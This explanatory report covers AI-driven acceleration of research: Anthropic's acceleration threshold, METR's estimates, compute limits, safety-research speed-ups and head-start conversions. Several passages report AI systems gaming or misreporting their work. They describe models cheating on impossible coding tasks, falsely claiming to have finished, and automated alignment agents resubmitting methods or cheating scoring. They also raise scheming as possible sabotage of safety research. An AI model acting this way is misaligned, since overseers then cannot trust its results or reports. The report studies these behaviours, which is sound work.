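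The model also uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, which puts no ceiling on the speed-up from added labour. Forethought's median speed-up of 8 is well below the 30 that the formula's simplest version gives for 900 times the labour, so the estimate already allows for some friction. But at ρ = −0.4, which represents a tight compute bottleneck, the initial speed-up would be 4.8. Held for a year, that would give about 2.4 years of overall progress, short of the three-year mark. Someone who believes in such a bottleneck should therefore put the chance of reaching that mark well below 60%. Erdil and Barnett, whose work Forethought discusses, doubt that a software feedback loop would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Bostrom, by contrast, found a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible.

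### Has the acceleration begun?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it is the company's own account of itself. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration, when a year brings as much capability progress as two years would at baseline. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research, or the pace it would expect without that contribution. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling and finds it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it.

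In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, and it was fairly confident that the speed-up during 2025 had come from causes other than AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models Anthropic had on 15 July could plausibly have already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Because the estimates are so close to 2, small choices in the analysis determine whether they fall above or below it.

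The best outside evidence is METR's October assessment, which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

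METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't cause it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but couldn't explain why it has lasted. Readers can't check the 80% estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it cautions that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

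Anthropic's staff give a much larger figure for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This fits Cotra's estimate that doubling the pace requires a labour multiplier of around 10, an agreement she finds surprisingly close. But the agreement could easily be luck, because the 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

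Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is weak because it extends a steep curve from a few months of self-graded data, and leading research under supervision is still some way from doing it unsupervised.

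On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner quotes the filing, in which the company bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was unsure. The two documents are consistent because the system card is about a released model and the filing is based on a forecast. Acting on a forecast makes sense when benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, but it makes the claim harder to check because Anthropic has not published the forecasts. In the filing, the company doesn't specify which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

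Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's work but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Naam's objection that benchmark charts overstate what AI can do in real work applies to the 1.9 figure too. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this problem in their model by separating narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter across the economy. A company could double its pace of progress on narrow capabilities while barely changing its pace on broad ones.

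Still, the evidence has moved towards acceleration during 2026. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. It seems likely that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before on tasks that are easy to check, in large part because of AI. On those tasks, a six-month lead at Anthropic now covers about as much progress as eleven months did before October 2025. It is much less clear whether the same is true of other companies, or of work that is harder to check.

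### When compute growth slows

Companies have increased their training compute very quickly, and they could run short of money, electricity or chips. They may also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic did when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Either would reduce the capability gained per month.

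The effect of a chip shortage is larger than it first appears, because chips also run the experiments that improve software. In Forethought's equations, software improves with research effort but gets harder to improve as it gets better. Suppose companies' research staff and their compute for experiments both grow at the same steady rate as their training compute. Software then settles into a growth rate that is proportional to it:

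growth of software = (λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

λ measures the benefit of extra parallel effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Since both parts of effective compute now depend on chip growth, halving that growth eventually halves the pace of capability progress.

Software progress responds with a delay when the growth of chips and staff slows. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, half from chips and half from software. If the growth of chips and staff halves, the total first drops to 0.9 OOM a year, because researchers are still benefiting from earlier investment. As software progress slows too, the total gradually falls to 0.6 OOM a year. The deception test's lead would still be six months, but it would shrink from 0.6 OOM of capability to 0.45 and then to 0.3.

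Growth in time horizons would slow in the same way if horizons keep rising in step with effective compute. Going from tasks that take a person a working week to tasks that take a working month is about two doublings. That would take eight months if horizons double every four months, and sixteen if the pace halves.

Automated research could weaken this link between chips and progress, because AI labour grows as software improves, even without new hires. If labour and compute matter equally and r is below 1, Forethought's equations imply that software eventually grows r ÷ (1 − r) times as fast as compute. At r = 0.5 they grow at the same rate, and at r = 0.75 software grows three times as fast. A higher r makes progress faster, but halving the growth rate of compute still eventually halves the rate of progress.

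If r is above 1, software can keep improving at an increasing rate with a fixed stock of chips, until it nears its limit. A slowdown in chip production would then delay full automation but might do little to stop the acceleration that follows. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that r will be above 1 when AI takes over the research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that today's feedback loops are still too weak to sustain themselves, so for now a chip shortage would probably slow automated research too.

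## How fast safety research itself could go

METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic describes how fast the company's models are improving. Nobody has good evidence that safety research speeds up by a similar amount, though safety researchers use many of the same AI tools. Chan and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether the tools help safety teams as much as other teams. Companies could find out by surveying both groups, or by running randomised comparisons of work done with and without AI.

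Without such data, anyone who wants to estimate the *safety multiplier*, which is how many times faster safety research advances than it would at a stated baseline pace, has to look at what the work involves. Let s be the share of a project's time that AI cannot shorten, and suppose AI does everything else k times as fast:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Suppose building and running the deception test takes 80% of the project's time, and deciding whether it really detects deception takes the other 20%. If AI does the first part ten times as fast and can't help with the second, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would go only 5 times as fast. The same limit applies to capability projects, but the share that AI can't shorten may be smaller.

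### Checking results

Much of that share is checking. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge it. "Number-go-up" work, such as raising a benchmark score, is fairly easy to judge by its results. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of judging it by running more experiments. For conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the far future, people have little way to judge the work except thinking hard, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith groups a lot of alignment research with ordinary science and some with philosophy.

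Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why capability researchers have an easier task. They can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do something terrible once people rely on it, but they can't safely deploy it to find out. They instead study substitutes, such as weaker models or models deliberately trained to lie, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful model. A test that catches every small model trained to deceive might still miss a large one that learned to deceive by itself.

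Combining evidence is also hard. Five tests for deception might each miss a deceptive model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same model about once in 3,000 cases. If the mistakes all come from the same wrong assumption, all five will miss it 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will misjudge how independent the mistakes are, so a safety assessment built entirely from correct papers could still be badly overconfident.

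Handing the research to AI could make errors harder to find. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, while GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time.

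AI reviewers help mainly when they find flaws. A researcher can usually confirm a flaw that an AI reviewer finds in the deception test, but if the reviewer finds nothing, she can't tell whether the test is sound or the reviewer missed something. AI could therefore multiply the number of safety papers without a similar increase in the number of results that a company can safely act on.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* accepts that safety work may be harder to verify and may need more conceptual breakthroughs, but argues that it isn't drastically different from research in other fields. The argument has some merit, since capability researchers also rely on inconclusive evidence, as when they guess from small experiments whether an idea will help a much larger model. But they can then test the guess by training the larger model. A wrong guess costs them money, whereas a wrong guess about alignment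 could put a dangerous model into use before anyone notices the mistake.

### Compute, access and review

Safety research may be less limited by compute than capabilities research. Many safety experiments examine an existing model instead of training a new one, and alignment theory needs hardly any compute, so extra labour should increase output more. If labour has a weight of 0.8 in the Cobb–Douglas formula for safety research (an illustrative figure), ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 6.3 times the output, compared with 3.2 times if labour and compute have equal weight.

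But a safety team that wants thousands of AI agents working around the clock needs a lot of chips, which its company could use to build its next model instead. And the experiments that need little compute mostly involve small models, so the advantage shrinks as researchers move to models big enough to be dangerous.

Researchers outside the leading companies also have to wait for the strongest models. They can't study an unreleased model or use it as a research assistant, while capability researchers inside the company can start using it as soon as it works. One proposal is that companies use each new model only for safety research during its first month.

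Human review could become a bottleneck even if everything else speeds up. Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review, while the people who review them may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to do the review. But AI systems keep much fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. If AI takes over routine work, researchers could also spend the saved time on review, although they could just as easily spend it making models stronger.

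### Which research areas speed up first

One forecaster spent about a week estimating which areas of AI research would be the first to go ten times as fast because of AI. The forecaster chose five safety areas and five capability areas and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make automation easier. The ratings combined the forecaster's own judgement, based on skimming papers, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster gave the most weight to how easily researchers can check results and how little the work depends on compute.

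| Research area | Type | Ease of checking | Low need for compute | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that helps models use tools) | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Later stages of training | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
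| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| First stage of training | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work people can't easily judge) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Four of the five capability areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is the first stage of training, where progress depends heavily on chips. The average score is 6.4 for capability areas and 5.2 for safety areas.

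The forecaster admits that the result is sensitive to the weights. Easier checking adds 1.18 points to the capability areas' average lead of 1.24, but their greater need for compute subtracts 1.05. These almost cancel, so most of the lead comes from smaller factors, such as how much insight the work needs and how much companies want to automate it. Doubling the weight on compute would cut the lead to about 0.14. The scores also only rank the areas, so a lead of 1.24 points could mean a few weeks or several years.

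Commenters on the forecast disagreed with several of the ratings. One thought the forecast gave too much weight to *scheming*, the possibility that AI systems deliberately sabotage the research. Scheming would affect safety work far more than capability work, but it may never happen, and in that case the two might speed up together. The forecaster had already given this factor a small weight, and capabilities stay about 0.9 points ahead without it.

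The same commenter also expected capability research to become slower to check. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, researchers would have to give a new model longer tasks and wait for the results to find out whether it is better. Many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. Some capability improvements would also remain quick to check, because researchers can measure whether a model is cheaper to train or run without a harder test, and can use perplexity to measure progress in pretraining. The forecaster largely deferred to the commenter on how long the tasks take.

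Another commenter suggested adding a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. For example, a thousand mediocre examples of an AI inserting a security hole could help someone build a detector, while a few mediocre ideas for improving training are useless. The forecaster agreed that this helps AI control in particular, but it also helps generate data for capabilities research, and the forecaster didn't change the conclusion.

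### What researchers report about their own work

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher writes that a year earlier they had thought AI that was still safe to use might speed up safety research two or three times. They had thought a tenfold speed-up would need AI capable enough to pose a serious risk of takeover. By the time of writing, they thought AI only somewhat better than existing models might be enough for a tenfold speed-up. Even if models stopped improving, they expected 6 to 12 months of better tools to make their own work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year before.

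The researcher's team was trying to split a neural network's parameters into understandable parts. Most of the work was running many versions of an experiment on tiny models, looking at the results, changing the method slightly and trying again. Agents could do several rounds of this on their own, then bring the researchers the best results and some ideas for what to try next. The researcher did not expect current models to design good changes to the method, but thought seeing several options might help a person think of a better one.

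Two months later, the same researcher cut the estimated speed-up from 3–5x to 1.5–2x. The team had moved from tiny models to real ones, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret. Most of the work was now thinking hard about which version to try. The higher estimate applied to an earlier phase of the project. A commenter who had already built a fast experimental setup doubted that even the tedious parts would be easy to hand over to agents.

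These are one person's guesses, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made their tasks 3 times as fast, but when asked in three different ways how much AI multiplied the value they produced, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. This is partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher can now build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, but the project may not need one.

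Even the lower figures could be too high. In METR's early-2025 study of software developers, participants overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the survey gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more for the value of their work. METR was able to check the output of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier study or because their work is different. The survey covered technical workers in general, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so it can't show whether AI helps safety researchers less than others.

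### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most detailed evidence on safety research specifically comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study in which AI agents tried to fix ten known problems, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaks of private information. Each problem already had public benchmarks, so the agents could see whether they were making progress.

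Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up, then spent about 30 minutes training a small model on a single chip. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

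The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on *Petri*, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour during a conversation. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method but could not test it and try again. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

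On deception, Anthropic's summary reports scores of 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans. But the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the 85% comes from the agents' best method in each of several runs. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human idea scored very roughly 65% to 70%. Chen and colleagues warn that even the agents' score is too high, because it is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. They don't treat the experiment as a direct comparison, since the humans couldn't improve their ideas.

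This makes it hard to derive a safety multiplier. The agents needed about one working day to overtake people who had each spent about a working day, which on its own is no speed-up. But an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 plus chips, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

The agents' advantage was that they could try about 150 methods in two days, which would take a person making three attempts a day ten working weeks. This speed depends on short experiments. Five agents working in parallel can finish 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours. If each run took three days, because the problem only appeared when a model worked alone for a long time, the same search would take three months. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to be like this, and warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly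 than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The commenter on the forecast expected the opposite, that long tests would slow capability research more. Who is right probably depends on whether the important failures show up in short tests.

The study also offers weak evidence about conceptual judgement. Thirty runs that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own starting point. But all the agents had read the same published research, and in the work on flattery, 98% of their methods used one known technique. The agents were good at refining existing methods for problems that people had already defined and learned to measure. On a problem without a benchmark, someone would first have to define the problem and find a way to measure it.

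Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later version drops "reliably" from the title and restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They caution that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating, and that future agents might.

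In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is closer to what a company would need, because a future model might have to improve a successor stronger than itself. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the 65% was measured with the same kind of audit that the agent was optimising for. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training.

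In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked together on the open-ended safety problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to the weak supervision, far more than human researchers did, but also found ways to cheat the scoring.

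### Work that has to happen in order

The need for serial time could also slow safety research. This possibility is the basis of an argument against a common defence among capability researchers, that their work is good on balance because it also helps alignment, perhaps twice as much as it helps capabilities.

Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Working in parallel, 180 people could do 900 of these in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each require 25 years of serial work, so the whole project takes at least 25 years.

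If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Suppose some capability research completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. The project then fails, because the remaining problems still take 25 years and only 24 are left. The gain looks large in person-years, but extra people can't make up for lost time in serial research as they can in parallel research.

The argument's supporters think that alignment needs a lot of serial work. Studying how current models behave is mostly parallel, because many people can make observations at once. Working out the right concepts for minds and goals may be more like developing general relativity, which took one person years of thought. Some fields have also had to wait for a new generation of researchers who learned the old ideas well enough to see what was wrong with them. If alignment needs several such generations,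 last-minute money and talent won't be enough.

The numbers are chosen so that losing two years decides the outcome. If AGI were 40 years away, the project could lose two years and still finish, and the 900 person-years would be worth more than the lost time. If it were 10 years away, the serial problems could not be solved in time with or without the capability research. The supporters can answer that nobody knows how long the serial part is or when AGI will arrive, so any loss of time carries some risk of not finishing before AGI.

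Another reply is that alignment may not need deep theory. Developers might align each generation of AI well enough to help align the next, mostly through experiments. Bowkis and colleagues analyse a plan like this. It works only if the first generation isn't scheming and each step is small enough for the current generation to handle. The steps must also happen in sequence, since nobody can test a model before its predecessor has helped to build it.

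AI could shorten serial work by thinking faster. An AI researcher that thinks five times as fast as a person and works 24 hours a day instead of 8 would do 15 months of thinking in a month. It would solve a problem that would take a person 25 years in 20 months. At the 30-fold thinking speed that Forethought assumes for fully automated research, the same problem would take 10 months. Cotra suggests that the window between automated AI research and uncontrollable AI might last a year or less. If so, the slower AI researcher would still finish too late.

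Thinking faster doesn't make experiments finish sooner. If 2 of the 25 years are spent waiting for training runs, the researcher who does 15 months of thinking in a month finishes the other 23 years of work in about 18 months. Adding the 2 years of waiting brings the total to roughly three and a half years. Capability researchers would also have the same fast-thinking AI, which could shorten the window.

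The 15-fold figure comes from an early attempt to estimate how much alignment research could be done in a short period with capable AI. In this scenario, the cautious coalition stops advancing capabilities to work on alignment. If it trained its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, the same chips could then run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million *tokens* (short pieces of text) a second.

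The estimate assumes that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, and that the model produces them in ten parallel streams of ten. Each stream runs at 50 tokens a second, so the model thinks five times as fast as a human. Each month of the coalition's lead would then be worth 15,000 people working for 15 months. (The inputs give about 40,000 people, but they are too rough for the difference to matter much.) With a thousand times the training compute and a four-month training run, the 15,000 rises to 1.5 million.

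The original calculation comes with the caveat that its assumption of 100 tokens is more or less made up. If the true number were 1,000, the coalition would get a tenth as much work. The calculation also treats AI systems as interchangeable with human researchers, although they would probably be much better at some tasks than others, and the tasks they did worse could hold up the rest. If people had to supervise each step, the number of supervisors and how fast they think would limit the pace. And if a rival stole the model, the lead would disappear at once.

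How much the coalition achieved would also depend on the safety research people had done beforehand. Agents could make quick progress on a problem that already had a clear definition and a reliable way to score answers. If nobody had worked out what to measure, the coalition would have to use part of its lead to do that first, and that might be the step that 40,000 fast-thinking agents could speed up least.

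## Converting a head start between months and capability

If 40,000 fast-thinking agents could redo a piece of safety research in a week, the people who did it first are only a week ahead, however many months the work took them. That week could still matter if AI improves a lot in that time. Converting between months and capability therefore requires separate estimates of when the result would otherwise have arrived and how fast capability grows until then.

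### The basic conversion

The capability lead is the pace of AI progress added up over the time between a result's actual date and its counterfactual date:

capability lead = ∫ pace(t) dt, from the actual date to the counterfactual date

The integral adds up the progress made in each short stretch of time at that stretch's own pace. Suppose the deception test comes out on 1 January instead of 1 July, and AI gains 0.1 OOM a month through April and 1 OOM a month in May and June. The capability lead is then 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 2.4 OOMs, and the first four months account for only a sixth of it.

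If the pace is steady, the sum becomes a multiplication. Let v be the baseline pace and c the capability multiplier:

capability lead = v × c × calendar lead

One OOM a year is a convenient round value for v. Forethought uses the same rate to convert the 6 to 16 OOMs by which AI software might still improve into 6 to 16 years of progress. A six-month lead equals 0.5 OOM at that pace and 5 OOMs at ten times that pace.

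People who compare discoveries across history have a similar problem. The forum discussion *Which scientific discovery was most ahead of its time?* treats a ten-year head start in the 20th century as about as impressive as a fifty-year one in ancient Greece. This amounts to assuming that science moved about five times as fast in the 20th century.

The multiplier c and the pace v must refer to the same baseline. In a small survey of forecasters, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing by at least the same factor in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year of progress at the old pace would then take four months. Anyone who uses this definition should also measure v over 2018 to 2024. Multiplying a c of 3 by the pace of 2026 would count any speed-up since 2024 twice.

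The labour multiplier can't be used as c either. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* guesses that a labour multiplier of 10 would make overall AI progress about 3.2 times as fast (range 2.8 to 4.6), so a six-month lead would be about 1.6 OOMs, not the 5 that using the multiplier as c would give.

The conversion also works from capability to months, which is useful when a safety project has a side effect on capabilities. Suppose the deception test includes a trick that makes training 12% more efficient, or 0.05 OOM, and nobody else would have found it for years. At 1 OOM a year, every later capability milestone arrives about 0.6 months sooner. At 10 OOM a year, each arrives about two days sooner.

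### What fixes the counterfactual date

The formula treats the calendar lead as fixed, but faster AI progress may also change the counterfactual date. Whether it does depends on what would otherwise have produced the result.

Some results depend on how quickly an institution acts. To require deception tests, a US agency would have to publish a draft rule, collect and answer comments, and publish a final version. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, estimated that this takes 12 to 24 months. A project that gets the draft ready three months sooner will probably bring the rule forward by about three months, regardless of AI progress in the meantime. Similarly, if a trial requires observing a deployed model for a year, starting it a month sooner means finishing a month sooner.

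For results like these, the calendar lead stays constant, but the capability lead depends on the pace of capability progress. The three-month lead equals 0.25 OOM at the baseline pace, 2.5 OOMs at ten times the baseline and zero during a full pause. The date may not be completely fixed, because officials can hurry in an emergency and researchers can cut a trial short.

Other results would have to wait for an AI that can find them. Carlsmith uses the term *alignment MVP* ("minimum viable product") for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that with such a system, people can do at least as well as they would have with human labour alone, but much faster. If he is right, most results that people could find today have a counterfactual date soon after the alignment MVP arrives.

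Suppose nobody else is working on the deception test, and an AI could invent it once effective compute is 2 OOMs higher than today. The capability lead is then 2 OOMs, however quickly or slowly AI gets there. Only the calendar lead changes:

calendar lead = 2 OOMs ÷ (v × c)

A head start of two years at the baseline pace becomes four years at half the pace and 2.4 months at ten times the pace. During a pause, the AI that would have found the test doesn't arrive, so the calendar lead keeps growing until the pause ends or a person finds the test.

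The calculation assumes that people use the AI's result as soon as the AI can produce it. If they need another month to check it, the counterfactual date is a month later. At ten times the baseline pace, that month adds about 0.8 OOM to the lead.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* raises the possibility that early AI systems good at every part of alignment research could quickly make today's technical work obsolete. But it points out that much of the value of today's research comes from cases where alignment research doesn't speed up before AI becomes dangerous. The 2-OOM lead would matter a great deal if AI became dangerous after 1 OOM.

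### Work that others would have to redo

In the original deception example, a second lab is already working on the same problem. The counterfactual date then depends on how much work that lab has left and how fast it works. Let w be the number of months the remaining work would take at the baseline speed, and let s be the safety multiplier. The second lab finishes in w ÷ s months, so:

calendar lead = w ÷ s

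Putting this into the earlier formula gives:

capability lead = v × w × c ÷ s

The table shows results for six months of remaining work (w = 6), a baseline pace of 1 OOM a year and AI progress at ten times that pace (c = 10). All three figures are illustrative.

| Safety multiplier (s) | Calendar lead | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 5 OOMs |
| 3 | 2 months | 1.67 OOMs |
| 10 | 0.6 months | 0.5 OOM |
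| 30 | 0.2 months | 0.17 OOM |

When c and s are equal, they cancel and leave v × w, so the row for s = 10 gives 0.5 OOM, the same as if neither kind of research had sped up. The calendar lead shrinks to a tenth, but each month of it contains ten times as much progress.

If the multipliers differ, the capability lead changes by their ratio, c/s. When safety research speeds up more than capabilities research, as in the bottom row, the head start shrinks in both months and capability. A higher c with the same s increases only the capability lead, while a lower s increases both.

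To be comparable, c and s need the same kind of definition. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the forecast of which research areas will speed up first, defines a tenfold speed-up as doing in one year, with AI's help, what a field would do in ten years with current tools. That baseline depends on the date of the forecast, because current tools were better in 2026 than in 2023. So a tenfold safety multiplier measured against one year's tools can't simply cancel a tenfold capability multiplier measured against another year's.

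When several routes could lead to the same result, the fastest one sets the counterfactual date. Suppose AI progress runs at ten times the baseline and safety research at three times. The second lab would then finish its six months of work in two months, during which AI would advance 1.67 OOM. But if an AI only 0.5 OOM more capable could invent the test by itself, that AI would arrive in 0.6 months, so the capability lead is 0.5 OOM. If AI progress pauses before then, the second lab sets the date instead.

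Within a single route, the slowest necessary step determines the date. If nobody would rely on the test until a one-year trial had finished, and the trial could run while the second lab was still writing its paper, speeding up the lab's work would not bring that date forward.

### When the unit changes the ranking

Some leads shrink when research speeds up and others don't, so a funder can rank the same two projects differently depending on whether it measures their leads in months or in capability progress. Suppose project A develops a deception test that would take another lab six months to redo. Project B prepares the paperwork so that a standards body adopts an existing test one month earlier.

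The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will make both capability research and safety research ten times as fast, and a 40% chance that neither will speed up. The standards body works at its usual speed either way.

| | No speed-up (40%) | Both ten times as fast (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, calendar lead | 6 months | 0.6 months | 2.76 months |
| Project B, calendar lead | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
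| Project A, capability lead | 0.5 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 0.5 OOM |
| Project B, capability lead | 0.08 OOM | 0.83 OOM | 0.53 OOM |

Project A looks nearly three times as good as Project B when measured in months, but B is slightly ahead in orders of magnitude (OOMs). B's average capability lead comes almost entirely from the fast scenario, where AI makes ten months of ordinary progress during one month at the standards body.

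Project B gives the larger average lead in OOMs when the chance of the fast scenario is above about 56%. If p is that chance, B's average lead is (1 + 9p) ÷ 12 OOMs, which equals A's 0.5 when p is 5/9. B gives the larger average lead in months only when p is above about 93%. Between those figures, A is ahead in months and B in OOMs, so the funder has to decide which unit matters.

The reversal depends on safety research speeding up enough in the fast scenario. If it speeds up only threefold, A's capability lead there rises to 1.67 OOMs and its average to 1.2, so A beats B on both measures at any probability. If it speeds up thirtyfold, A's average falls to 0.3 OOM, and B is further ahead. The funder's estimate of s can therefore matter as much as the choice between months and OOMs.

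Comparing the averages also requires assuming that an OOM is worth the same in both scenarios. A funder who expects fast AI progress to make every safety result less useful would discount the 0.83, and B's small advantage in OOMs would disappear.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

Similar confusion arises when people say that one company or country is "six months ahead" of another. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates several things that this could mean, using a model of two countries that are both developing AI:

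- The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between their best models.
- The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level.
- The *catch-up time* is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead.

In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that halted. This is because the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, so the follower's progress slows.

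In a simplified version of the model, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and the gap starts at 100 points. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and closes the remaining gap by copying at a rate of 13.2% a month. At first this adds up to 16.6 points a month, which would cover 100 points in six months if it continued. While the leader keeps moving, the gap stays open and the follower keeps copying at the same pace. Once the leader stops, copying slows as the gap shrinks. The follower is still 31 points behind after six months and catches up after twelve.

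The general formula is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's gains from copying to its gains from its own research when the leader halts. In the example, u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, so catching up takes twelve months. Without copying, the catch-up time would equal the calendar lag in this simplified version.

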